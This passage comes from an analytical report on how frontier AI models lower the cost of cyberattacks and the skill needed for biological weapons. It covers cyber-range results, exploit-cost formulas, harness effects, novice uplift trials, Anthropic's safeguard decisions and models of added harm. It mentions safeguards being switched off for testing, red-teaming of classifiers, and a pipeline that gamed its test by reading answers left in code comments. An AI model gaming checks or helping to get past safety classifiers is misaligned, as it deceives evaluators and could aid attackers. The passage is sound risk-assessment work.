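On these crude assumptions, Mythos Preview was not clearly cheaper than a hired expert in April, although discounts for text the model had already processed could lower its bill a good deal. The model would have mattered more to someone who could not hire an expert. The test was also easier than attacking a real company, because the institute had placed the agent inside the network, there were no active defenders, and the agent was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but that nobody could yet say how it would do against good defences.

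By December 2026 the AI Security Institute had results from a much harder range, which its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as a simulated company with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the range the first time the institute used it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the institute had spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps and that its staff had expected it to last much longer.

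| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but the medians are a better guide to what an attacker would pay. The median cost of the same complete task fell by 61% between one version of Astra and the next, a before-and-after comparison that the smart-contract study lacks. The model also succeeded twelve times in a row, which would be unlikely if it failed more than about 22% of the time.

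Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several ways in which the range was still easier to attack than a real company. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so in effect they began with a foothold. The $168 therefore covers what an intruder does after getting in, and getting in would cost extra. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. Automated controls were running, but no security team was watching. Nobody has reported how long human attackers would need. Some news coverage instead compared the five-hour run with the five months spent building the range, which is a different task.

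The institute had also switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards. An attacker using the public version would have to get past them or get the same abilities another way, and the $168 doesn't include the cost of doing either. But the institute calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools or more computing might get more out of the same model. The National Cyber Security Centre warns in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that such progress changes the risk for every organisation.

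How much the missing security team matters is uncertain, but another evaluator's results suggest that it could matter a lot. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate skills. Average success rose from 85% to 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% at evasion, which means avoiding detection. If evasion is hardly improving, it may become the bottleneck for attacks on any company that watches its network closely. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against "fully hardened targets", but the model broke into Zero Energy in every finished run. The foothold may explain part of the difference. "Hardened" also has no agreed definition, so evaluators can use the word for defences of very different strength.

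### Writing exploits and finding flaws

To attack software through a new flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw and then write an exploit for it. A model could make one of these jobs much cheaper and barely affect the other. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence, assesses the two jobs separately and reaches a different conclusion about each.

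To measure how well models write exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and plotted models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had seen tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to full marks on the older benchmarks. On SCONE-bench, where ten models together had exploited about half of the contracts, Mythos Preview exploited every flaw that Anthropic tested.

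Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 average, or about 3.6 times as many. But the organisations had also begun to search much harder, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models through Project Glasswing. If spending on the search rose to more than 3.6 times its earlier level, the average cost of finding a flaw increased. Nobody has published the spending figures needed to check this.

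Epoch AI also looked at curl, a widely used data-transfer program that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in identifying which flaws were serious and raising fewer false alarms.

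Cheaper exploits may help attackers even if finding flaws has become no cheaper. Software makers publish notices of flaws when they fix them, and many users take weeks or months to install the fix. During that time, an attacker can turn the published description into a working exploit without having to find a flaw. Several of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index test almost exactly this task, since they give the model a description of the flaw at the start. This is why Epoch AI expects that wide access to such models would force organisations to install fixes much faster.

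Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports an experiment in which the company had seven generally available models look for the same critical flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. An older model failed after 25 hours and $350. According to Xint, the models available in May 2026 could not find the flaw, but finding it cost $43 in July and about $4 in September. Xint sells AI tools for finding flaws, so it benefits if customers believe that attacks are becoming cheap. The experiment also covers only one flaw, which Xint knew was there.

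### The price of a model call and the price of an attack

Pesoli and colleagues explain why prices like Xint's can mislead. A researcher who runs a model on code with a known serious flaw has already done part of the search. A real attacker doesn't know where to look and pays for every run that finds nothing. The attacker must also work out which of the model's reports are true and which of those are useful. The price of using the model covers only part of this work.

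Their main example is the claim, which spread after Mythos Preview was announced, that the model had found a "$20,000 bug". Anthropic had reported that a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most famous one, in the operating system OpenBSD, cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. If "several dozen" means between 24 and 48, the average cost per finding was at most $833 for 24 findings and at most $417 for 48. Some of the findings may have been duplicates, or errors that no attacker could use.

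Pesoli and colleagues turn this into a formula. In words, the cost of each flaw that an attacker could exploit is

(model use + checking the reports + testing whether the flaws are exploitable) ÷ (number of reports × share that are real × share of the real ones that are exploitable)

Quoting only the price of a model call uses the first term in the numerator and ignores the two shares in the denominator. The omissions can be large. In an earlier project, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports about the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, accepted 22 of them, about one in five, as security flaws. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that an expert would need half an hour to two hours to check each report, at a total cost of $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 for each real flaw. The cost of running the model is not public, but even if it was as high as $20,000, it came to only $909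 per flaw, so people's time could easily have cost more than the model.

The gap is wider still for finished exploits. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit Firefox flaws and got two crude exploits, or $2,000 each. They worked only in a test version of the browser with some of its protections removed. In 2024 the exploit broker Crowdfense was reportedly offering up to $3 million for a previously unknown way into Chrome. That is more than a thousand times as much, but the ratio doesn't measure how much cheaper AI has made browser attacks, because the broker pays for an exploit that works reliably against a fully protected browser, goes unnoticed and belongs to nobody else. The $3 million is also a buyer's offer, which may be far more than the exploit cost to develop.

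The objection holds against estimates that treat the bill for model use as the full price of an attack, but it is weaker against tests of whole attacks. A Zero Energy run ended with control of a network, so no person had to check a list of suspected flaws, and the $168 includes the model's failed attempts. On SCONE-bench, checking takes almost no work because the agent can see whether its simulated balance went up. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms partly because it could write an exploit to confirm that a flaw was real. As models get better at checking their own findings, one of the largest costs in the formula falls along with the model bill, though attackers still face the added costs of avoiding detection and collecting the money.

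Pesoli and colleagues also argue that attackers use whichever reliable route is cheapest, and that this often involves no exploit. They cite a 2025 Verizon report in which 20% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, 22% with stolen passwords and 16% with phishing. If a stolen password for a company costs $500, cutting the price of an exploit from $20,000 to $2,000 saves the attacker nothing. The lower price helps people attacking targets for which no cheap password is for sale. To claim that its model lowers the cost of an attack, a developer therefore has to compare the cost of attacking with the model to the cost of the cheapest existing route, which none of the tests described here did.

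### The software around the model

Almost all of these tests ran the model with other software, often called a harness or scaffold, that gives it tools, passes it files and records its results. If the harness accounts for most of a test's result, the savings may be wrongly attributed to the model, and restricting the model would not raise the cost of attacks again.

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, tried to measure separately what the model and the system around it contribute. They planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and had a very small model look for them, one with 1.2 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2. They put the model in a hand-built pipeline with conventional tools for spotting suspicious code and triggering crashes, and the system found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop. Without the hand-built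 parts, the model did not trigger a crash with any of the nine flaws, though it pointed to the right line of code for two.

The conventional tools had produced nearly all the results. The pipeline credited the model with one find, which another component had already made. An early version of the system had got a perfect score by reading answers the team had left in code comments, a mistake that a single overall score would have hidden.

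Riegler and colleagues call this a case study. They used one small program and adjusted the pipeline over five versions to catch those nine flaws, so the perfect score shows little about other software. They also tested only one size of model here, so they cannot say how much less a stronger model would need the pipeline. For more capable models, they cite a separate experiment in which researchers changed only the harness, and the same model's success rate on 89 computing tasks ranged from about 20% to 80%.

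The Zero Energy results are evidence that the model matters too. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the range, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs that finished. The institute acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, but it is hard to attribute so large a change to the surrounding software alone. It seems likely that a weak model needs a specialised harness to do anything useful, and that a strong one can do much of the harness's job itself. Both Astra models built some of their own tools during the test.

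A stronger model helps novices more than skilled attackers. People who understood software security spent months designing the pipeline in the nine-flaw experiment. A novice could not have built it, and would have got almost nothing from the small model alone. A model that works well in a simple harness saves the novice those months of expert labour, which are worth far more than any difference in token prices. A criminal group with good programmers gains much less, because it can build the pipeline itself.

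But a novice can use a harness that someone else has published. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre said in November that attackers' costs were falling, largely because hacking frameworks were widely available and worked with cheap models. These frameworks let people with little skill get more out of unrestricted models. Restricting one model also achieves less if a rival's model can replace it in the same harness. Riegler and colleagues point out that a second developer's model had completed the institute's 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts by the end of April, within weeks of Mythos Preview.

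A developer can separate the model's contribution from that of the harness, the software around the model, by running its new model and an older, freely available one in the same harness, then repeating the comparison in the best harness it can find. If the new model completes part of an attack for $200 and the old one needs $400 in the same harness, the new model has halved the cost of that part. If both need about $200 in the better harness, most of the saving came from the harness, and restricting the new model would do little to raise the cost again.

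Riegler and colleagues argue that a developer's own test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since someone with a better harness or more computing power may get more out of it. They propose that developers publish their results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions. They concede that this uncertainty is the best argument for restricting access, because a developer that cannot tell how much others will get out of a model has reason to be careful about who can use it.

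## Measuring the fall in the skill needed for biological weapons

Dollars and hours are reasonable units for measuring the difficulty of a cyberattack, because nearly all the work happens on computers. Making a biological weapon is physical work, and the main obstacle is a lack of skill, not money. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and still failed. An attacker can't easily buy the skill, because a scientist offered the job may refuse and call the police.

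Some of the skill needed to make a biological weapon is information, which a textbook, a search engine or a chatbot can supply. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing and find hard to pass on in text. A cook can read in a recipe that dough should be kneaded until it is ready, but learns what "ready" feels like by kneading. Laboratory workers also learn through practice to keep samples free of contamination and to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. A model that answers every question correctly could remove the main barrier for a novice if that barrier is information, but may leave the novice almost as helpless as before if it is tacit knowledge.

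By early 2025, models were already very good at answering troubleshooting questions in virology. In a post for the model-evaluation organisation METR (2026), a biosecurity researcher recalls that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on such questions in their own specialities. Two studies published in February 2026 examined what novices could do with models of that generation, one in a laboratory and the other at a computer.

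### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The nonprofit Active Site ran the laboratory trial between June and August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report recruiting 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they roughly resembled the people with "basic technical backgrounds" in Anthropic's threshold for known weapons.

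After four hours of training in how to use AI models, participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless. Staff told participants the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

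Hong and colleagues chose their main measure in advance. It was the number of people who completed all three central tasks, which they call the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few to show whether the models helped. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but two more successes in the group with models would have put that group ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by two and a half.

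The trial was this imprecise because the tasks turned out to be much harder than the team had expected. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large nine times out of ten. If models had really doubled the odds of success (successes divided by failures), the success rate would have risen from 6.6% without models to about 12% with them. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting that increase. By a rough calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate itself would require at least 250 people per group.

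The trial provides better evidence of how often novices succeed than of whether models help them. With four successes among 77 people, the true success rate for novices like these is probably between about 1% and 13%, far below the 40% the team had planned for. The models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks. But five people with almost no experience and no AI also completed the core sequence, so lack of skill stopped most, but not all, novices who had a stocked laboratory.

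These results surprised most specialists. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The median prediction was 12% without models and 27% with them. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate predictions, 30% and 40%.

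### Progress short of completion

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also looked for smaller effects. They fitted a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks and allowed for differences between tasks and between people.

| Outcome | Success with models ÷ success without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core sequence, combined analysis | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
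| A typical single task, combined analysis | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The best estimate is that models made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, and the analysis gives an 85.5% probability that they helped at all. The team chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a test fixed in advance. It suggests that models are unlikely to have made success much more than two and a half times as likely.

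People with models also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Even the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, although it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

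A real benefit at one step can add very few people to the number who finish the whole sequence. People with models succeeded at growing cells about 1.25 times as often as those without. If the extra people who succeeded had finished the sequence as often as the others who grew cells, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 8.2%, or roughly one more person in a group of 77.

Tacit knowledge explains some of the results, but less than one might expect. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. The team had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the people without models managed it. Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty was getting the right information. The models often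 recommended the wrong sequences and materials. People who used them made their first requests for materials sooner but asked for the right ones no more often than people without them.

Wrong answers caused some of the failures, and models have become more accurate since 2025, so later models may help more. Better answers would help little if poor manual technique had caused most of the failures.

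Participants with models may not have made the most of them. Two in five never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong, and those who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think them less helpful, while people without models became more convinced that they were missing something useful.

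An attacker's work would be harder than the participants' in some ways and easier in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do the tasks separately, so the trial could not measure whether models help someone obtain equipment or complete a whole project. But the sessions came to only 156 hours, and participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help. Someone willing to spend a year on the project would have far more time to learn from mistakes, with or without a model.

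### Questions answered on a screen

Researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, got a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer computing tasks, usually one each.

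In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models had an accuracy of just over 17%, compared with about 5% for those without, or roughly three and a half times as high. The study describes them as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. The smaller ratio is still a large effect, although novices with models gave a wrong answer about five times out of six.

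Zhang and colleagues also had scores from experts working without AI on four of the problem sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three. On a test of knowledge about human pathogens, the novices scored 41.3% and the experts 31.0%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical troubleshooting questions, the scores were 27.7% and 22.2%. The experts scored higher in molecular biology. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which somewhat favors the novices in the comparison. The comparison also doesn't show how well an expert would do with the same models.

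Novices using models often did worse than the models alone. On the molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which suggests that some of the others rejected correct answers they could not judge. Novices with models beat the best model alone on one general test of very hard questions, but a few participants had found questions from that test online.

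Models gave no advantage on one set of problems, a long virology design task in which novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%. Everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of what a model could contribute, because participants only had to read the right source, not find it. They had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, which makes the result harder to interpret. If their explanation is right, some of the 4.16-fold advantage came from help with finding information, and a novice with a good supervisor or reading list would gain less from a model.

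### How both results can be true

The two studies used many of the same models, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so differences between the models are unlikely to explain the gap in results. The difference in tasks is a better explanation, because an on-screen task ends once somebody submits the right answer, while a novice in a laboratory still has to carry out the procedure, notice when it has gone wrong and work out why.

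Wrong answers also do more damage in a laboratory than on a test. A novice who accepts a wrong answer on a test loses only that question, but a novice who orders the wrong materials because of one may lose a week and not discover the cause. An expert would often spot the mistake. Novices need a model's help most but lack the knowledge to recognise the mistake, which may be worded as confidently as the rest of the model's output.

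The laboratory trial was so imprecise that chance could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. A 3.5-fold improvement, like the one measured on screen, would exceed the upper limit of every interval that Hong and colleagues report. Most likely, the models of mid-2025 made it much easier for a novice to find out what to do but only slightly easier to do it.

Zhang and colleagues go further, writing that models may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge", and that more people could now attempt to misuse biology. More attempts are plausible, since an attempt needs only a plan and some confidence. The evidence on tacit knowledge is much weaker, because none of the participants did any laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect in real laboratories remains an open question.

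The study also reports that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with stronger protections, so this finding mostly concerns older kinds of safeguards.

### Anthropic's decision to act without proof

Anthropic had added those protections in May 2025, before either study's results came out. Its policy at the time grouped protections into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASL), and all its earlier models had been at ASL-2 or below. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 but said it had "not yet determined" whether the model was capable enough to need that level.

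The policy allowed this because it required the stronger protections both when a model reached a capability threshold and when the company could not show that the model was far enough below one. Anthropic had shown this for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but expected that it might soon be unable to. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company therefore began preparing before it had the models it expected to come close to the threshold. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials had found that models noticeably helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this contributed to the decision. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time and left it at ASL-2.

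The new restrictions on use were narrow. Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones, to stop users from getting extended help through the whole process of making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up. It also paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers. More than a hundred security controls protected the model's weights from theft, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems, since a thief would need to copy a very large file.

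Anthropic could not have waited for proof without holding Opus 4 back for a long time. The Active Site trial, which included Opus 4, began the month after the model's release. Its results, reported nine months after the release, did not settle whether the models helped. According to a METR post by a co-author of the trial, the work cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. AI companies typically plan to release a model a few days to a few weeks after finishing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial's participants were in the laboratory.

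The post proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the quicker tests used for each release can be trusted. It also proposes building protections before any trial shows a need for them, because they take months to develop and early use reveals which harmless requests they block by mistake. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten its protections after a release if a trial has worrying results, so for an open-weight model the evidence would have to come before the release.

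A critic could reply that if uncertainty is enough to justify a restriction, no realistic test result will ever lift it. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might remove or adjust the protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold. But small trials can seldom show that a model gives no help, and the company has since reversed the burden of proof. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the document it published on the model's capabilities and safety tests, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would class the model as crossing the threshold for known weapons unless it had "compelling evidence to the contrary". It also wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model had crossed that threshold.

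The critic is right that the threshold no longer distinguishes between frontier models. Acting on it early was still reasonable in 2025, because the block was narrow, Anthropic could undo it, and acting too late could have been catastrophic. The same reasoning is a much weaker argument for a broad block, such as the one on almost all biology questions that Anthropic put in place when it launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

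### Results from later models

Both of the February studies tested models that are now long out of date. The newest in the laboratory trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which became available only after the trial had started. By November 2026, Anthropic had reached the third version of its Fable and Mythos models (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Novices using 2025 models scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% by itself in September 2026.

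Most of the newer evidence on how much such models help people comes from Anthropic's own system cards. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons had up to 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked the plans for 18 possible errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

| Group | Number | Average fatal errors |
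|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview also did significantly better than six who had only the internet. But nobody wrote a plan that would have worked, and the best plan had two fatal errors. People using Opus 4.6 made more errors than people had made with the older Opus 4.5, which is a reason not to read much into differences between groups this small. The earlier participants also had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours. The model working alone did about as well as trained biologists working with it, much as Zhang and colleagues had found with novices. Anthropic stressed that even a perfect plan would leave much difficult laboratory work to do.

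The tests of Mythos 5 in June gave the strongest sign that a model can replace specialised knowledge. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat every team with one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five biologists and Mythos 5.1, the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. The results show that the models narrowed the gap between specialists and other biologists, but they do not directly measure how much the models helped either group, because every team had one.

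Anthropic had five teams use Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, an operations expert and an experienced AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, and the least uplift in acquiring and producing the agent, which involve the most physical work. Every plan had at least one critical gap. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not test the model's designs in a laboratory.

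In its September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. The newer models resemble those in the Active Site trial in this respect, and a novice would still struggle to use them safely or successfully.

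Nearly everyone in these later tests had advanced scientific training, so the most recent evidence is of little use for the threshold on known weapons, which concerns novices. The best evidence on novices is from 2025. Helping trained biologists could still be dangerous, because they have the tacit knowledge that novices lack and may need only the information. But it would add far fewer new attackers than helping novices to the same degree.

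Anthropic's public explanation of its safeguards, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), is worded more confidently than its system cards. It states that the model could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning abilities the actor could not find anywhere else. It does not specify how skilled that actor is, though it later discusses sophisticated groups and state weapons programmes. The claim therefore does not establish that novices would gain such uplift, and it is compatible with the company's doubts about whether the model crosses the threshold for people with basic training.

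Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict the results of repeating the laboratory trial with the models of 2026. After seeing the first trial's result, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with models to complete the core sequence, rising to 11% in a repeat in 2030. They also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3% before they learned the trial's result and 0.2% afterwards. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and only 5% without.

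## Calculating how much harm a lower cost adds

The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected harm to rise proportionally less than novices' laboratory success. Their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak slightly more than doubled, to 0.7%, when they imagined a fivefold rise in success, and was 1.3% when they imagined half of the novices succeeding. One likely reason is that the estimates include laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices. Another is that an attacker needs more than skill.

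The quickest way to estimate how much harm a lower cost adds is to ask people for the risk directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if models gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. But forecasters can disagree enormously, which a median doesn't show. In Parry and colleagues' first round, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. To find out where they disagree, people have to split the estimate into parts.

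### Four routes from lower cost to more harm

Lowering the cost of an attack can raise any of the four numbers that Murray and colleagues combined: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage each success causes.

A lower cost may let more people afford an attack. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* models people and groups who compare what a dangerous AI capability is worth to them with what it costs to acquire. As the cost falls, the capability becomes worth acquiring for steadily more of them. The same reasoning applies to an attack, but the people who become able to afford one may be less dangerous on average than those who already could.

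*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how likely one person or a very small group is to cause an epidemic with an engineered virus. In the main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make an influenza virus, and also helps with planning the attack. The number of people able to make such a virus rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the yearly chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. The chance rises less than the number of people because most of the newcomers have less training, and Righetti judged them several times less likely to try than people with doctorates in laboratory biology. These estimates are very uncertain, and the 90% interval for the yearly chance with AI runs from 0.15% to about 13%.

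Each attacker may also try more often. A criminal who needs a week for each break-in instead of a month can attempt about four times as many. But the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest source of change in any of Murray and colleagues' nine models. Most of the estimates came from language models, whose explanations included the greater risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure for running more attacks. Those limits may matter less for automated attacks, such as GPT-5's search for flawed smart contracts.

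An AI model can also make each attempt more likely to succeed. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) assumes for simplicity that a successful attacker gains the full value of a target, so an attack pays on average if that value times the chance of success exceeds the attack's cost. Suppose the target is worth $10,000 and the attack costs $2,000. With a 10% chance of success the attacker loses $1,000 on average, and with a 30% chance the attacker gains $1,000. A better chance of success therefore adds harm both because existing attackers succeed more often and because other people find the attack worth starting. This calculation assumes that the defender's spending stays fixed. The paper predicts that AI will improve defences more slowly than attacks, but if defenders respond quickly, the calculation will overstate the harm.

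The remaining way a lower cost adds harm is by leading attackers to targets that were once not worth the effort. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains this through fixed costs. An attacker has to study a program, write an exploit and test it, and most of this work is the same however many people use the program. Attackers have therefore concentrated on popular software, which has left obscure and poorly maintained programs fairly safe.

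*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. The invented figures below show what happens when a model cuts that cost by 90%.

| | Popular program | Obscure program |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Income at $2 per victim | $2,000,000 | $10,000 |
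| Cost of the exploit before | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Profit before | $1,800,000 | –$10,000 |
| Cost of the exploit after | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Profit after | $1,980,000 | $8,000 |

The attack on the popular program was already very profitable, and the cheaper exploit adds only 10% to the profit. For the obscure program, the same percentage cut in cost turns a loss into a profit. One such program adds little harm, so the total added harm depends on how many programs were just short of being profitable to attack.

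Zhuo and colleagues point out that cheap attempts can also be profitable when nearly all of them fail. GPT-5's search of smart contracts was an example, though it made a profit only before counting wages.

A model may also raise the profit from each victim. Ransomware usually treats all victims alike because reading each one's files would take too much labour. Carlini and colleagues tested language models on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, a failed energy company. A model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool, with fewer false alarms. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run and the cheapest models cost $60 to $100, or at most 67 cents per employee. A model also discovered an executive's affair with a colleague, which a blackmailer could use. Attackers have usually had to choose between hitting many victims crudely and a few carefully,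 and Carlini and colleagues expect models to let them do both. They based this on models from early 2025, which were worse than expert hackers at finding and exploiting flaws. Today's much stronger models make the argument more plausible.

Murray and colleagues' estimates for ransomware fit this account. With AI, the number of criminals attacking small companies rose and so did their successes, while the number attacking large companies hardly changed. But for attacks on infrastructure, the number of attackers grew more for large targets than for small ones.

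Because the factors multiply, several modest increases can produce a large one. If a model increases the number of attackers by 50%, the attempts per attacker by 20% and the chance that each attempt succeeds by 50%, while the damage per success stays the same, the total harm is 2.7 times as great (1.5 × 1.2 × 1.5).

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula for cyberattacks and subtracts the harm that would happen without AI. That baseline is hard to establish. The paper puts the yearly damage from cybercrime at $500 billion, based on an estimate with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. Across that interval, a model that raised the total by 10% could add between $10 billion and $100 billion a year.

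Anterola and colleagues account for restrictions by multiplying the harm with AI by a single number. It is 1 for a model that the public can use through a programming interface, less than 1 for more limited access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. They chose these numbers as illustrations and acknowledge that this part of the calculation has the weakest evidence.

### The uplift model

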